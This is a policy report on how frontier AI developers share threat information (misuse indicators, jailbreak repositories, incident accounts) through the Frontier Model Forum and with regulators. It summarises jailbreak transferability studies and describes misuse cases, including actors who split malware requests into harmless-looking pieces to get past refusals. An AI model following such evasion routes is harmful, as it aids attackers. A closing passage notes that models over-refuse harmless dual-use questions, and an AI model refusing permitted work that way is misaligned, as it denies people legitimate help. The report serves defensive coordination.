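# Threat Information Sharing Among Frontier AI Developers and With Regulators

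## What threat information is and who exchanges it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, learn a lot about how people abuse and attack those models because they run the services where much of the abuse happens. Facts about misuse, attacks, weaknesses or dangerous capabilities are threat information when they help another party protect its models or the public. Six developers have had an agreement since March 2025 to share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry-funded non-profit. European Union law also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a regulator.

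A hypothetical case shows why developers exchange threat information. A group uses a chatbot from developer A to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords. A's security staff notice, investigate for two weeks and close the accounts. The next morning the group registers with developer B, using the same email address and payment card. B doesn't know about the ban and sees only a new customer who wants a polite message translated into Japanese and, a day later, a script that lists the programs running on a computer. Neither request breaks B's rules, and B's staff would have to repeat the investigation that A has already finished. A saw the drafts, but it doesn't know who received the emails, whether anyone fell for them, or where the group went next.

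OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a covert influence operation, a campaign of disguised political messaging, that Anthropic exposed in 2025. Through Anthropic's public report, OpenAI's investigators linked the campaign to an actor they had banned a year earlier in an operation they called "A2Z". The actor may have moved to Anthropic's models after the ban or may have used both companies' models all along. OpenAI also describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that are innocent or abusive depending on their context. Often another company has the missing context.

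In a later case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later returned to have status reports edited, and OpenAI's staff inferred from them that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also mentioned AI models, especially Chinese ones, that the operators ran locally. A developer cannot monitor a model running on someone else's machines, so even if the large American companies shared everything they knew, they would still miss part of such a campaign.

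Developers also differ in how well they guard their models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. This is true for an attacker who can switch freely between developers, and developers can make switching harder by telling each other when they ban someone.

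### Why each company would rather receive than give

Developer A has little reason to tell B anything. Once A has closed the accounts, a rival has to deal with the group. Writing up the case takes staff time, and the write-up may show that A's safeguards failed for two weeks.

Suppose that sharing one case adds 2 units of effort and risk for the company that shares it, and saves each of five other companies 1 unit. The six together are 3 units better off, but the company that shared is 2 units worse off. If all six share one case each, every company saves 5 units, takes on 2 and ends up 3 ahead. But a company that stays silent while the others share saves 5 and takes on none. Whatever the others do, each company is 2 units better off staying silent, and if all six reason this way, nobody shares and nobody gains. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and the silent company a free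 rider.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds a free-rider problem of this kind among frontier developers and lists obstacles to their solving it on their own: building trust between competitors, antitrust law, the difficulty of making credible commitments, and differing worldviews. Developers still have a reason to help prevent a rival's disaster, because it could turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. The comparison is not encouraging, though, since the nuclear industry built its collective regime in reaction to events. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that the commercial race can distort the costs and benefits of careful development, even for companies that publicly promise it.

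Companies have more reason to share when they deal with one another month after month, because members can then cut off a company that only takes information. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that any sharing body encourage reciprocity through membership fees, expected contributions, or access that depends on reporting. The agenda draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the priorities they scored. The reason given is that a failure or attack that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it recurs. These are expert judgements, not measurements. Several authors work for a company that sells security testing, but they do not list sharing among the recommendations that bear directly on its business.

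### Four kinds of threat information

The most concrete kind of threat information is the misuse indicator, a specific, checkable sign of misuse or attack such as a network address, a payment fingerprint or a pattern of requests. In 2025 OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. In at least one case the operators had reportedly sent phishing messages from the same email address they used to register with ChatGPT. Another company can check such an address against its own customer list in seconds, and the address reveals almost nothing about the safeguards of the company that shares it. After banning a separate group of Russian-speaking malware developers, OpenAI shared indicators with unnamed "industry partners".

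A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The part worth sharing is usually the underlying technique, which works again with other wording and perhaps on other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, open for comment until December 21, 2026, proposes scoring these techniques by how much capability they unlock, how wide a range of capabilities they unlock, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Some jailbreaks yield answers of little practical use, and without a common scale a company may spend its time patching those first. It is not always clear whether a method counts as a jailbreak. When ChatGPT refused the Russian-speaking developers' direct requests for malware, they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could assemble elsewhere.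 OpenAI does not regard the pieces as malicious in themselves, so strictly speaking no safeguard failed, but another developer would still want to know about the method.

Incident accounts describe what went wrong, or nearly did, how it happened, and what the company did about it. Gekker and colleagues mention North Korean operatives who obtained IT jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated images. A developer that caught such an applicant at the last interview could tell others which checks the applicant passed and which one they failed. Other developers can learn more from such an account than from an indicator, but sharing it is riskier because it exposes the company's workings and mistakes.

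The fourth kind is findings about a model's dangerous capabilities before anyone has misused them. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) begins its proposal for an AI threat centre with one such finding. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that the cyber abilities of its Mythos 5 model were hazardous enough to slow its release. A finding like this warns a competitor a few months behind that its own next model may have similar abilities. It also gives the competitor commercially useful information by showing how far ahead the leader is.

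The Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". It has no separate category for incidents, so members can share an incident under it only to the extent that it bears on one of those three. All four kinds of information go out of date quickly. Gekker and colleagues point out that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months because companies replace their models, which makes slow sharing much less useful than fast sharing.

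### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 12, 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the three activities in its title along four dimensions. People in the field often use the three terms interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
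| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

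In the invented case, A would be sharing information if it sent B the phishing group's email address. It would be reporting an incident if the campaign had caused a kind of harm the law lists and A notified the competent authority. Closing the accounts and tracing what the group had done with them would be incident response, which A's staff would lead, perhaps with outside lawyers or forensic specialists.

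Whether a disclosure is information sharing or reporting depends on more than who receives it. A developer that voluntarily briefs a government agency on a new capability or early internal test results is sharing information. Reporting follows a defined event and is usually a legal duty, although a company may also report voluntarily. Other sources use the terms more loosely. Felstead, for example, reserves "information sharing" for alignment methods, evaluation metrics and good practice, and calls the exchange of accidents and near misses between companies "incident sharing". The Forum counts near misses that fall below the threshold for a formal report as information sharing.

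The Forum wants sharing between companies kept separate from reporting to regulators, because companies would tell competitors less about near misses if doing so automatically created a duty to report them. It also wants narrow definitions of what companies must report, and deadlines that do not assume the analysis of causes is finished. It warns that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the means to respond. The argument that such a duty would discourage sharing is plausible, since it adds a legal burden to the 2 units in the example above. But the Forum's members are companies that would have to file the reports, and narrow definitions suit them for other reasons too. The Forum presented the brief at a workshop two days after publishing it. The slides, which the US standards institute NIST (2026) published under the same title, state that the Forum is not involved in mandatory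 incident reporting.

### Who takes part

Developers are the main source of threat information because they hold the account records and the conversations. The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies have also made pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, at 90% for its pledges to share with peers and government bodies. The score covers only G42's written commitments and doesn't show what it has shared.

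The Forum connects its members and provides the legal and technical arrangements for the exchange. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to a congressional subcommittee in June as an "industry-supported non-profit". *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance was planning a similar body, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls on the US Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, where companies in the sector could pool security information. Government agencies would contribute profiles of attackers and warnings of ongoing operations, and companies would contribute incident reports and newly discovered methods of attack.

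The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models and receives the incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA already runs channels for exchanging threat information with industry, and NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models and studies how their safeguards fail.

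Outside evaluators find jailbreaks that developers have missed. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. This role gives Gleave unusually good access, but also an interest in the issue. According to Gleave, developers listen to evaluators but dispute how severe their findings are, decide alone when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave also says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

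### Origins in 2023

The present arrangements go back to July 2023, when seven companies, including all six current members of the Forum, made voluntary commitments at the White House. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights a promise to share findings on how malicious users could get around safeguards, but the commitments are worded more softly. In the text reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies undertake to "work toward" information sharing and to set up or join "a forum or mechanism" for developing common standards. This mechanism "can facilitate" the exchange of information on emerging risks and threats, but the companies left open what they would share through it.

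The same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Frontier Model Forum. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* gives the new body the task of establishing "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information on AI safety and risks among companies, governments and others. The agreement under which members now share information followed only in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* attributes part of the delay to a year of work with members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. The agreement still did not include governments in May 2026, when the Forum described sharing with them as something to explore.

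Three limits explain much of that caution. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another. Confidentiality protects the users whose accounts a company investigates, as well as the company's own secrets. The version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) that more companies signed in September 2023 added a proviso that sharing must respect privacy laws, regulations and contracts. Finally, the material itself can be dangerous. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions tools that the Forum would like to share but considers too sensitive to publish.

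## What an indicator contains and how well it detects misuse

An indicator helps a second company only if it appears in that company's records, and mainly on the accounts it is meant to catch. A network of fake dating apps that Anthropic banned in 2026 shows how an indicator passes from one company to another and where that process can fail.

### The life of one indicator

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a network coded GTG-15001, in which a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the messages for about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these fake profiles talking with at least 25,000 real people. The studio also used other companies' models. A small model suggested replies to the paid workers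 behind the remaining profiles, and an image-editing model made profile pictures. The image model's provider probably saw little more than requests for portraits.

*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force) divides an indicator's life into discovery, assessment, sharing, deployment, detection, reaction and end of life. The guide is about ordinary network security, but the stages fit AI accounts well. The example used here is one item on Anthropic's list, the address of a proxy server in the United States. What other AI companies did with the address is not public, so the later steps in the example are hypothetical.

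The studio sent its requests to Claude through the proxy, which hid where they came from. An AI company's logs typically record the account, time and network address of each request. Once investigators suspect a few accounts, they can list the addresses those accounts share. The sign they extract is an address that carries the suspects' traffic and little else.

Recipients then have to judge how much an indicator proves. Anthropic assesses that the studio itself controlled the listed infrastructure, which matters for a proxy because many proxies serve unrelated people. Another account in the same report, which had drafted a grant application for poxvirus research, turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Its operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used. An address like that identifies the reseller but reveals little about any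 one customer. Anthropic rates its confidence in attributing some operations, but in the dating-app case it doesn't rate each address or domain separately. It does give the month in which it observed the proxy. Paine and colleagues consider an indicator of little use without context, and would like the sender to add the actor, the indicator's role in the attack, when someone last saw it in use and how long it should stay valid.

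The sender then attaches a handling label, which tells recipients how far they may share the information, and sends both. Anthropic divided its findings by audience. It published the domains, the proxy address, a backend server and the names of two app packages. It gave Apple and Google the identities of the app-store publishers and details of how the apps got through store review. It gave other AI companies the findings about their own models.

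If the image model's provider receives the address, its staff can watch for new connections and search old logs as far back as the company keeps them. Some AI services promise "zero data retention", meaning they don't store the content of requests, so a match on the address may lead to an account with no readable history. The operator of a biology platform in Anthropic's report used such a service to hide its prompts.

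If the search finds 40 accounts, a person has to review them. Thousands of requests for attractive faces could come from a games company or an advertising agency. In the original case, even Anthropic could not see the fraud in a single exchange, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The reviewer has to compare accounts and use the context that came with the address (the dates, the dating apps, and how the work was divided between models). Depending on the result, the provider may log further matches, monitor the accounts, or ban them.

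Finally, the provider can tell Anthropic how many accounts matched, how many of those matches were wrong, and what else it found. If it found a payment card or a second proxy, Anthropic could search its own accounts for that too. Anthropic reports sharing its findings with other AI companies but does not say whether they sent anything back. Once the studio gives up the proxy, the address may pass to an innocent customer, so every company that still has it on a watch list should remove it.

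Delay can make any of these steps ineffective. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its team's routine as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A company that strictly follows this order alerts the actor, by banning its accounts, before it warns anyone else. The proxy was observed in April and publicly reported five months later, in September, although the other companies may well have heard sooner.

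### What public threat reports include and leave out

OpenAI describes each scam in its February 2026 report under the headings actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact. In "Date Bait", a romance scam probably run from Cambodia, the actor used ChatGPT to write advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI prints a partly redacted excerpt from a status report in which the scammers listed each victim and the sum they hoped to extract. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

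For influence campaigns, Anthropic fills such gaps with public sources and data from other platforms, and one of its cases began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Google has a wider view, and the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines what the company sees on its Gemini models with findings from Mandiant, its subsidiary that investigates break-ins for victims. Another edition, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers misuse of AI tools made by others.

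Anthropic publishes many technical indicators directly in its reports. Google made the indicators behind its report on late 2025 available to registered users, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state backed hackers in late 2025*. In its biology cases, Anthropic withholds the names of institutions and countries and most technical detail, because the people involved are working scientists who may have meant no harm.

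Anthropic published no email addresses, payment details or text of the instructions to Claude for the dating apps. These are the things another AI company could most easily compare with its own accounts, and Anthropic may have sent them privately. Neither that case nor "Date Bait" comes with an error rate, so an outsider cannot tell how many innocent accounts the same signs would have flagged. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases, which it warns are not typical, and operations that nobody detected are missing. The reports are good evidence that one actor often uses several companies' models, but they can't show how common this is.

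### How long each kind of sign lasts

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a list of signs that AI companies could usefully exchange: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote the list with adversarial distillation in mind, but the same signs can reveal other misuse.

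Security specialists rank indicators in the Pyramid of Pain by how hard they are for an attacker to change. The bottom level is hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. The levels above are network addresses, domain names, traces left on machines, the attacker's tools and, at the top, the attacker's whole way of working. Paine and colleagues explain that indicators near the bottom are precise but easy to change, while those near the top last longer but take more work to find and also match more innocent activity. AlienVault, an open collection of indicators, gives an idea of the difference in effort. In January 2023 it held about 5.5 million file hashes of one common type, about 27,000 families of malicious software and 631 groups defined by their methods.

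The table applies this reasoning to AI accounts. The lifetimes are inferences from published cases, not measurements.

| Sign | How an actor changes it | Likely useful life | Who else may match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Rents another proxy or VPN connection | Short | Other customers of the same proxy |
| Payment or device fingerprint | Uses a new virtual card, or software that imitates another device | Short to medium | Customers of the same reseller, victims of card theft |
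| Hashed prompt | Changes one character | Very short, unless software resends a fixed text | Anyone who copied the same public text |
| Behavioural pattern | Reorganises the work | Longest | Legitimate businesses that work in a similar way |

Determined actors quickly replace the signs in the first two rows. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform, which gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Operators tied to Alibaba had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that relied on disposable email addresses and virtual cards. When they lost that pool, they soon moved their traffic to a second one. A Russian-speaking criminal group kept a stock of browser profiles built to defeat device fingerprinting.

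Behaviour is harder to replace because it follows from what the actor is trying to do. The dating-app personas had to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages, deny that they were automated and deflect requests for a video call. A French advertising agency that filled about 70 fake news sites demanded the same output structure, exact character limits and three or four internal links in every article. An actor can change details like these only by rebuilding working software. AI is making that easier too. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did.

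A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can simply run the calculation backwards to recover the text. Two companies can therefore compare codes to learn whether they have received an identical prompt. But the code depends on the exact characters, so "Write a warm reply to Anna" and "Write a warm reply for Anna" produce codes that look unrelated, as do two prompts with the same purpose and entirely different words. If the dating studio put each persona's name into its instructions, 4,700 personas would have produced thousands of different codes for essentially the same prompt.

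Exact hashes still catch automated operations that send the same text repeatedly. Anthropic found influence operations that reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Even a small change defeats a hash of the whole file, but a company could hash each paragraph separately and look for the unchanged ones. Software that compares meaning would also catch paraphrases, but it would produce more false matches and make it harder to keep the original text private. Special matching techniques exist to address the privacy problem.

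### Formats and handling labels

Security teams have standard ways to exchange indicators. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for recording them. It has fields for the sign to look for, the dates between which it is valid, a confidence score and links to the actor behind it. A recipient can report a match by sending back a "sighting". TAXII is a protocol for passing these records automatically between companies' servers. Many organisations use MISP, an open-source sharing platform with its own format. These are all optional, and Paine and colleagues note that people often share a few indicators by email or in a blog post.

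Handling labels usually come from the Traffic Light Protocol. TLP:RED restricts information to the people in the original exchange. TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows recipients to share it within their own organisation, and TLP:AMBER also allows them to share it with the organisation's clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. Paine and colleagues swap the definitions of the two amber labels, so a reader who relied on their guide would think that TLP:AMBER+STRICT material could go to clients. AI developers would also have to agree on who counts as a client when millions of people and businesses use their models.

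A label specifies only who may see the information, not whether the recipient may ban an account based on it or use a shared jailbreak to train a filter.

STIX has standard fields for the domains and the proxy address in the dating-app case, but none for a prompt, the instructions an app gives to a model, the model version, the safeguard that failed or a payment card. Companies can add their own fields, but a recipient's software can use them only if both sides have agreed on what they mean. A company would probably describe the division of labour between three providers' models in a paragraph of free text for a person to read.

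An AI company also needs to know where to look for an indicator. A firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the internet, searches that traffic for a domain name. At an AI company, the name might appear in a customer's email address, in code the customer asks the model to write, or in a question about a news story. Any journalist who pasted a domain from Anthropic's report into a chatbot after September 2026 would have triggered a match. A useful record would therefore specify that the domain counts only in certain contexts, such as when an account's software connects to it.

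### How often a jailbreak works on another model

Unlike a network address, which is the same at every company, a jailbreak may work against one model and fail against another. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members have exchanged repositories of jailbreaks. How useful such a repository is depends on how many of its jailbreaks also work against the recipient's models.

Measured rates of attack transfer between models vary widely. *SoK* (2026), a review with its own experiments, used four models to write attack prompts and tested them on three others. Average success ranged from about 4% for the least transferable of 13 attack types to 43% for the most transferable. The three targets were fairly small models whose weights anyone can download, so the result may not hold for large commercial models. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks tuned on an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded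 against a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 21% of the time, a much lower rate than against several open models from other families.

Commercial models also respond differently to the same attacks. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested 40 attacks developed on an open model, unchanged, against models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two Claude models refused 25 and 26 of them outright, while the OpenAI and Google models each refused between zero and four. A model that does not refuse may still give a harmless answer, so these counts are not attack success rates. But they suggest that some companies would learn much more than others from the same 40 attacks.

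Attacks seem to transfer more easily from robust models to weaker ones. In the public competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks that beat the more robust models generally worked on less robust ones too, and models from the same provider had similar weaknesses. In *SoK*, three of the 13 attack types worked better on the new targets than on the models used to write them. A developer with well-defended models therefore has the most useful jailbreaks to share and can expect the least useful ones in return, which adds to the existing incentive problem with sharing. However, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) points out that competition participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

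Two studies help explain the spread. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared all pairs among 20 open models and found that the more alike two models are internally, the more reliably a strong jailbreak for one works on the other. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had the same training data and safety training but started from different random settings. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on its counterpart in only 27% of pairs. Yet the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded about 93% as often on the other.

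The 93% is the more relevant figure for a company that receives a repository, because the company cares more about whether the prompts work than how they rank. The figure is probably too optimistic for exchanges between developers, because the models in the experiment had a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and were far more alike than Claude and Gemini are.

The recipient of a shared jailbreak therefore has to test whether it works on its own models. If one in five works, a repository of 100 gives the recipient about 20 weaknesses to repair, and testing all 100 takes little effort. Most of these experiments replayed attacks unchanged, but a real attacker can adapt one that fails, so the recipient should not assume it is safe from the other 80.

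### Why most matches can be false

Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to an operation that another company has reported. The shared indicator flags 80% of the malicious accounts and only 0.1% of the innocent ones, which comes to 80 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is therefore malicious. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, checking every flagged account would take one person about 42 working weeks.

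A recipient can reduce false matches by searching a group with fewer innocent accounts. If the context shows that the operation makes portraits in bulk, and only 10,000 accounts do that, the same indicator flags about 10 innocent accounts. It still finds the 80 malicious accounts, provided that all 100 are in the smaller group. The sender therefore has a practical reason to describe the operation as well as send an address.

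Requiring a second sign can also reduce false matches. Suppose the second sign catches 50% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.01% of the innocent ones. Used alone, it would flag 50 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. If the company acts only on accounts that show both signs, and the signs are independent, it would act on half of the 80 malicious accounts flagged by the first sign, which is 40, and 0.01% of the 10,000 innocent ones, which is one.

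| Accounts the company acts on | Malicious | Innocent | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign only | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Both signs, independent | 40 | about 1 | 98% |
| Both signs, 100 shared false matches | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Both signs, 1,000 shared false matches | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |

With only the first sign, a company can fairly log the match, watch the account more closely, queue it for review and ask for proof of identity. Anthropic asks for proof when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans users who fail the check. An automatic ban would be wrong in more than 99 cases out of 100, and if six developers acted on the same indicator, an innocent customer could lose access to all six companies' models on the same day. A much more precise sign, such as an email address that only the actor has used, may justify suspending an account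 at once, as long as the company offers a quick appeal.

The right response also depends on whose account it is. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report used stolen API keys, the credentials that connect a customer's software to a model, for a month and mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Banning the accounts would have cut off the victims. The company should instead cancel the stolen keys and warn their owners.

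Requiring both signs misses 60 of the 100 malicious accounts. A company can limit this by monitoring accounts that show one sign and banning those that show both. But the benefit of requiring the second sign depends on the assumption of independence, which means that an innocent account with the first sign is no more likely than any other innocent account to have the second.

Resellers break that assumption. Their customers may share a proxy address and also a payment card, because the reseller pays for everyone. An innocent customer who matches on the address then also matches on the card. The second sign wrongly flags about 1,000 accounts. If the first sign also wrongly flags 100 of these, the company acts against 100 innocent accounts to stop 40 malicious ones. If the first sign wrongly flags all 1,000, only about 4% of the accounts the company acts against are malicious. Dependence has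 a smaller effect on how many malicious accounts the company finds, because if one sign catches 80 of 100 malicious accounts and the other catches 50, between 30 and 50 must match both.

Reports from different companies can depend on each other in the same way. If developers A and C both warn B about an address, but C learned of it from A, B has two reports of one observation. B should find out where C got the address before treating the second report as confirmation.

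## How the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement works

On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share threat information with one another. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement limits what members may share and what a recipient may do with it. The Forum has described these limits in several short documents but has not published the agreement.

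Before the agreement, the Forum tested information sharing on material that members were publishing anyway. It explored briefings on OpenAI's threat reports and on several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. A published finding is easy to start with because its author has already accepted that competitors will read it. The agreement lets members exchange information they would not publish.

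Public descriptions of the agreement suggest that no member has to share anything. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a written statement for a congressional hearing in June, calls it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". A company could apparently free-ride by signing it, reading what the others send and contributing nothing. Unpublished terms might prevent this, for example by cutting off a member that never contributes.

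### The three categories

Shared information must fall into one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate frontier models or access them without authorisation, and the Forum's examples are information about attackers, their methods and technical indicators. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

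The agreement's scope is deliberately narrow. In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together technical teams working on the same problems and gives them information they can act on, which keeps members willing to take part. Companies already have channels for ordinary security problems, such as a flaw in a widely used web server, and the agreement concentrates on the problems those channels handle badly.

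Taken literally, though, the definition of a threat excludes much everyday misuse. The invented phishing group that moved from developer A to developer B was a customer who asked for emails and scripts. It didn't break into or manipulate a model, and its emails were far from the mass-casualty risks that the Forum emphasises. The dating-app studio is less clear, because it defrauded lonely people but also used Claude from China, where Anthropic doesn't offer access, so its accounts were arguably unauthorised. Anthropic told other AI companies about the studio without specifying the channel. If members read the definition strictly, they need another way to exchange many of the misuse cases that they describe in their public reports.

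### What recipients may do with the information

The May brief lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use shared information. The table gives an invented example of each. In every example, developer A has sent developer B a jailbreak that gets models to write working attack code.

| Permitted use | What B might do with A's jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the attackers who use it |
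| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan for the day someone uses it on a large scale |
| Model evaluations | Add it to the tests for each new model |
| Safeguards | Improve the filter that screens requests |
| Safety research | Study why it works |
| Safety guidance | Revise its internal rules on when a known weakness should delay a release |
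| Monitoring and detection systems | Alert staff to traffic that resembles it |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check which of its own products are open to it |

Most of the nine descriptions require the use to serve safety or security. This matters because the same fact can be useful for both safety and business. Suppose A tells the others that its unreleased model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. B can use the warning to test its own next model more thoroughly, or it can conclude that A is about to launch a strong product and bring its own launch forward. Limiting what A shares can't prevent the commercial use without also removing the warning, but limiting how B may use the information can, at least on paper.

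It is much harder to check, however. A can remove a customer's name or a detail of its training method from a message before sending it, but cannot see what B does with the message afterward. A safety manager at B who has learned how capable A's model is will still know it in the next meeting about launch dates. Companies that have to exchange sensitive information sometimes restrict it to a small group of staff who take no part in commercial decisions. The Forum wants to connect technical teams, which would fit such an arrangement, but it has not disclosed whether the agreement requires one.

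Even a permitted use can have commercial value. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), given at the same hearing as Meserole's, describes how Google's threat intelligence group passes what it learns from fighting misuse to Google DeepMind, which uses it to improve both its models and the filters around them. If B uses a jailbreak shared by A in the same way, B may end up with a more precise filter that turns away fewer legitimate customers. This commercial benefit is probably acceptable when it comes with a safer model, and it would be odd to forbid it. But "safety purposes only" describes why a company uses the information better than it describes what the company gains.

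The list answers one of the questions that handling labels leave open, since it clearly allows B to train a filter on a shared jailbreak. It is less clear about whether B may suspend accounts. B may use an indicator to improve its monitoring, but none of the nine descriptions mentions suspending a customer, and the entry on incident response covers only plans made in advance. The full agreement presumably deals with this, since it would make little sense to let B detect an attacker and then forbid it to act. The list also doesn't include publishing the information or giving it to a government.

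### Legal and technical arrangements

The stated aims of the legal arrangements are to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum has also set up technical protocols for each of the three categories and infrastructure for exchanging information securely and confidentially.

The public documents give no further detail, including whether members can share information anonymously or whether the Forum's staff review each item before passing it on. Anonymity would make it easier for a company to report an embarrassing safeguard failure, but recipients couldn't ask it questions and might mistake two reports from the same company for independent confirmation. A staff review could catch a trade secret or working instructions for an attack, but it would also take time and give one more organisation access to dangerous material.

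What happens to a member that breaks the rules is also not public. If B used A's warning to bring forward a product launch, A would see only that B had launched early, which could have many explanations. A formal penalty would be hard to apply without access to B's internal discussions. The members' main protection is probably that they expect to keep dealing with one another, so a company suspected of misusing information will receive less of it from the others.

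### What members exchanged in the first year

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". It doesn't explain the protocols, but they sound more like remedies than threats, so members may also be telling one another how they fixed a problem. None of the examples is an indicator that points to a particular attacker or account, though the agreement covers indicators.

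The Forum has also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, requests that can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about growing a virus in cell culture may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack. The resources include documents on emerging practice for what models should output, and datasets for testing models. If five companies' models refuse a question and a sixth answers it in full, someone with bad intentions only has to find the sixth. With a common set of test questions, each company would see where its model differs from the rest, and the five could learn where they are refusing harmless requests.

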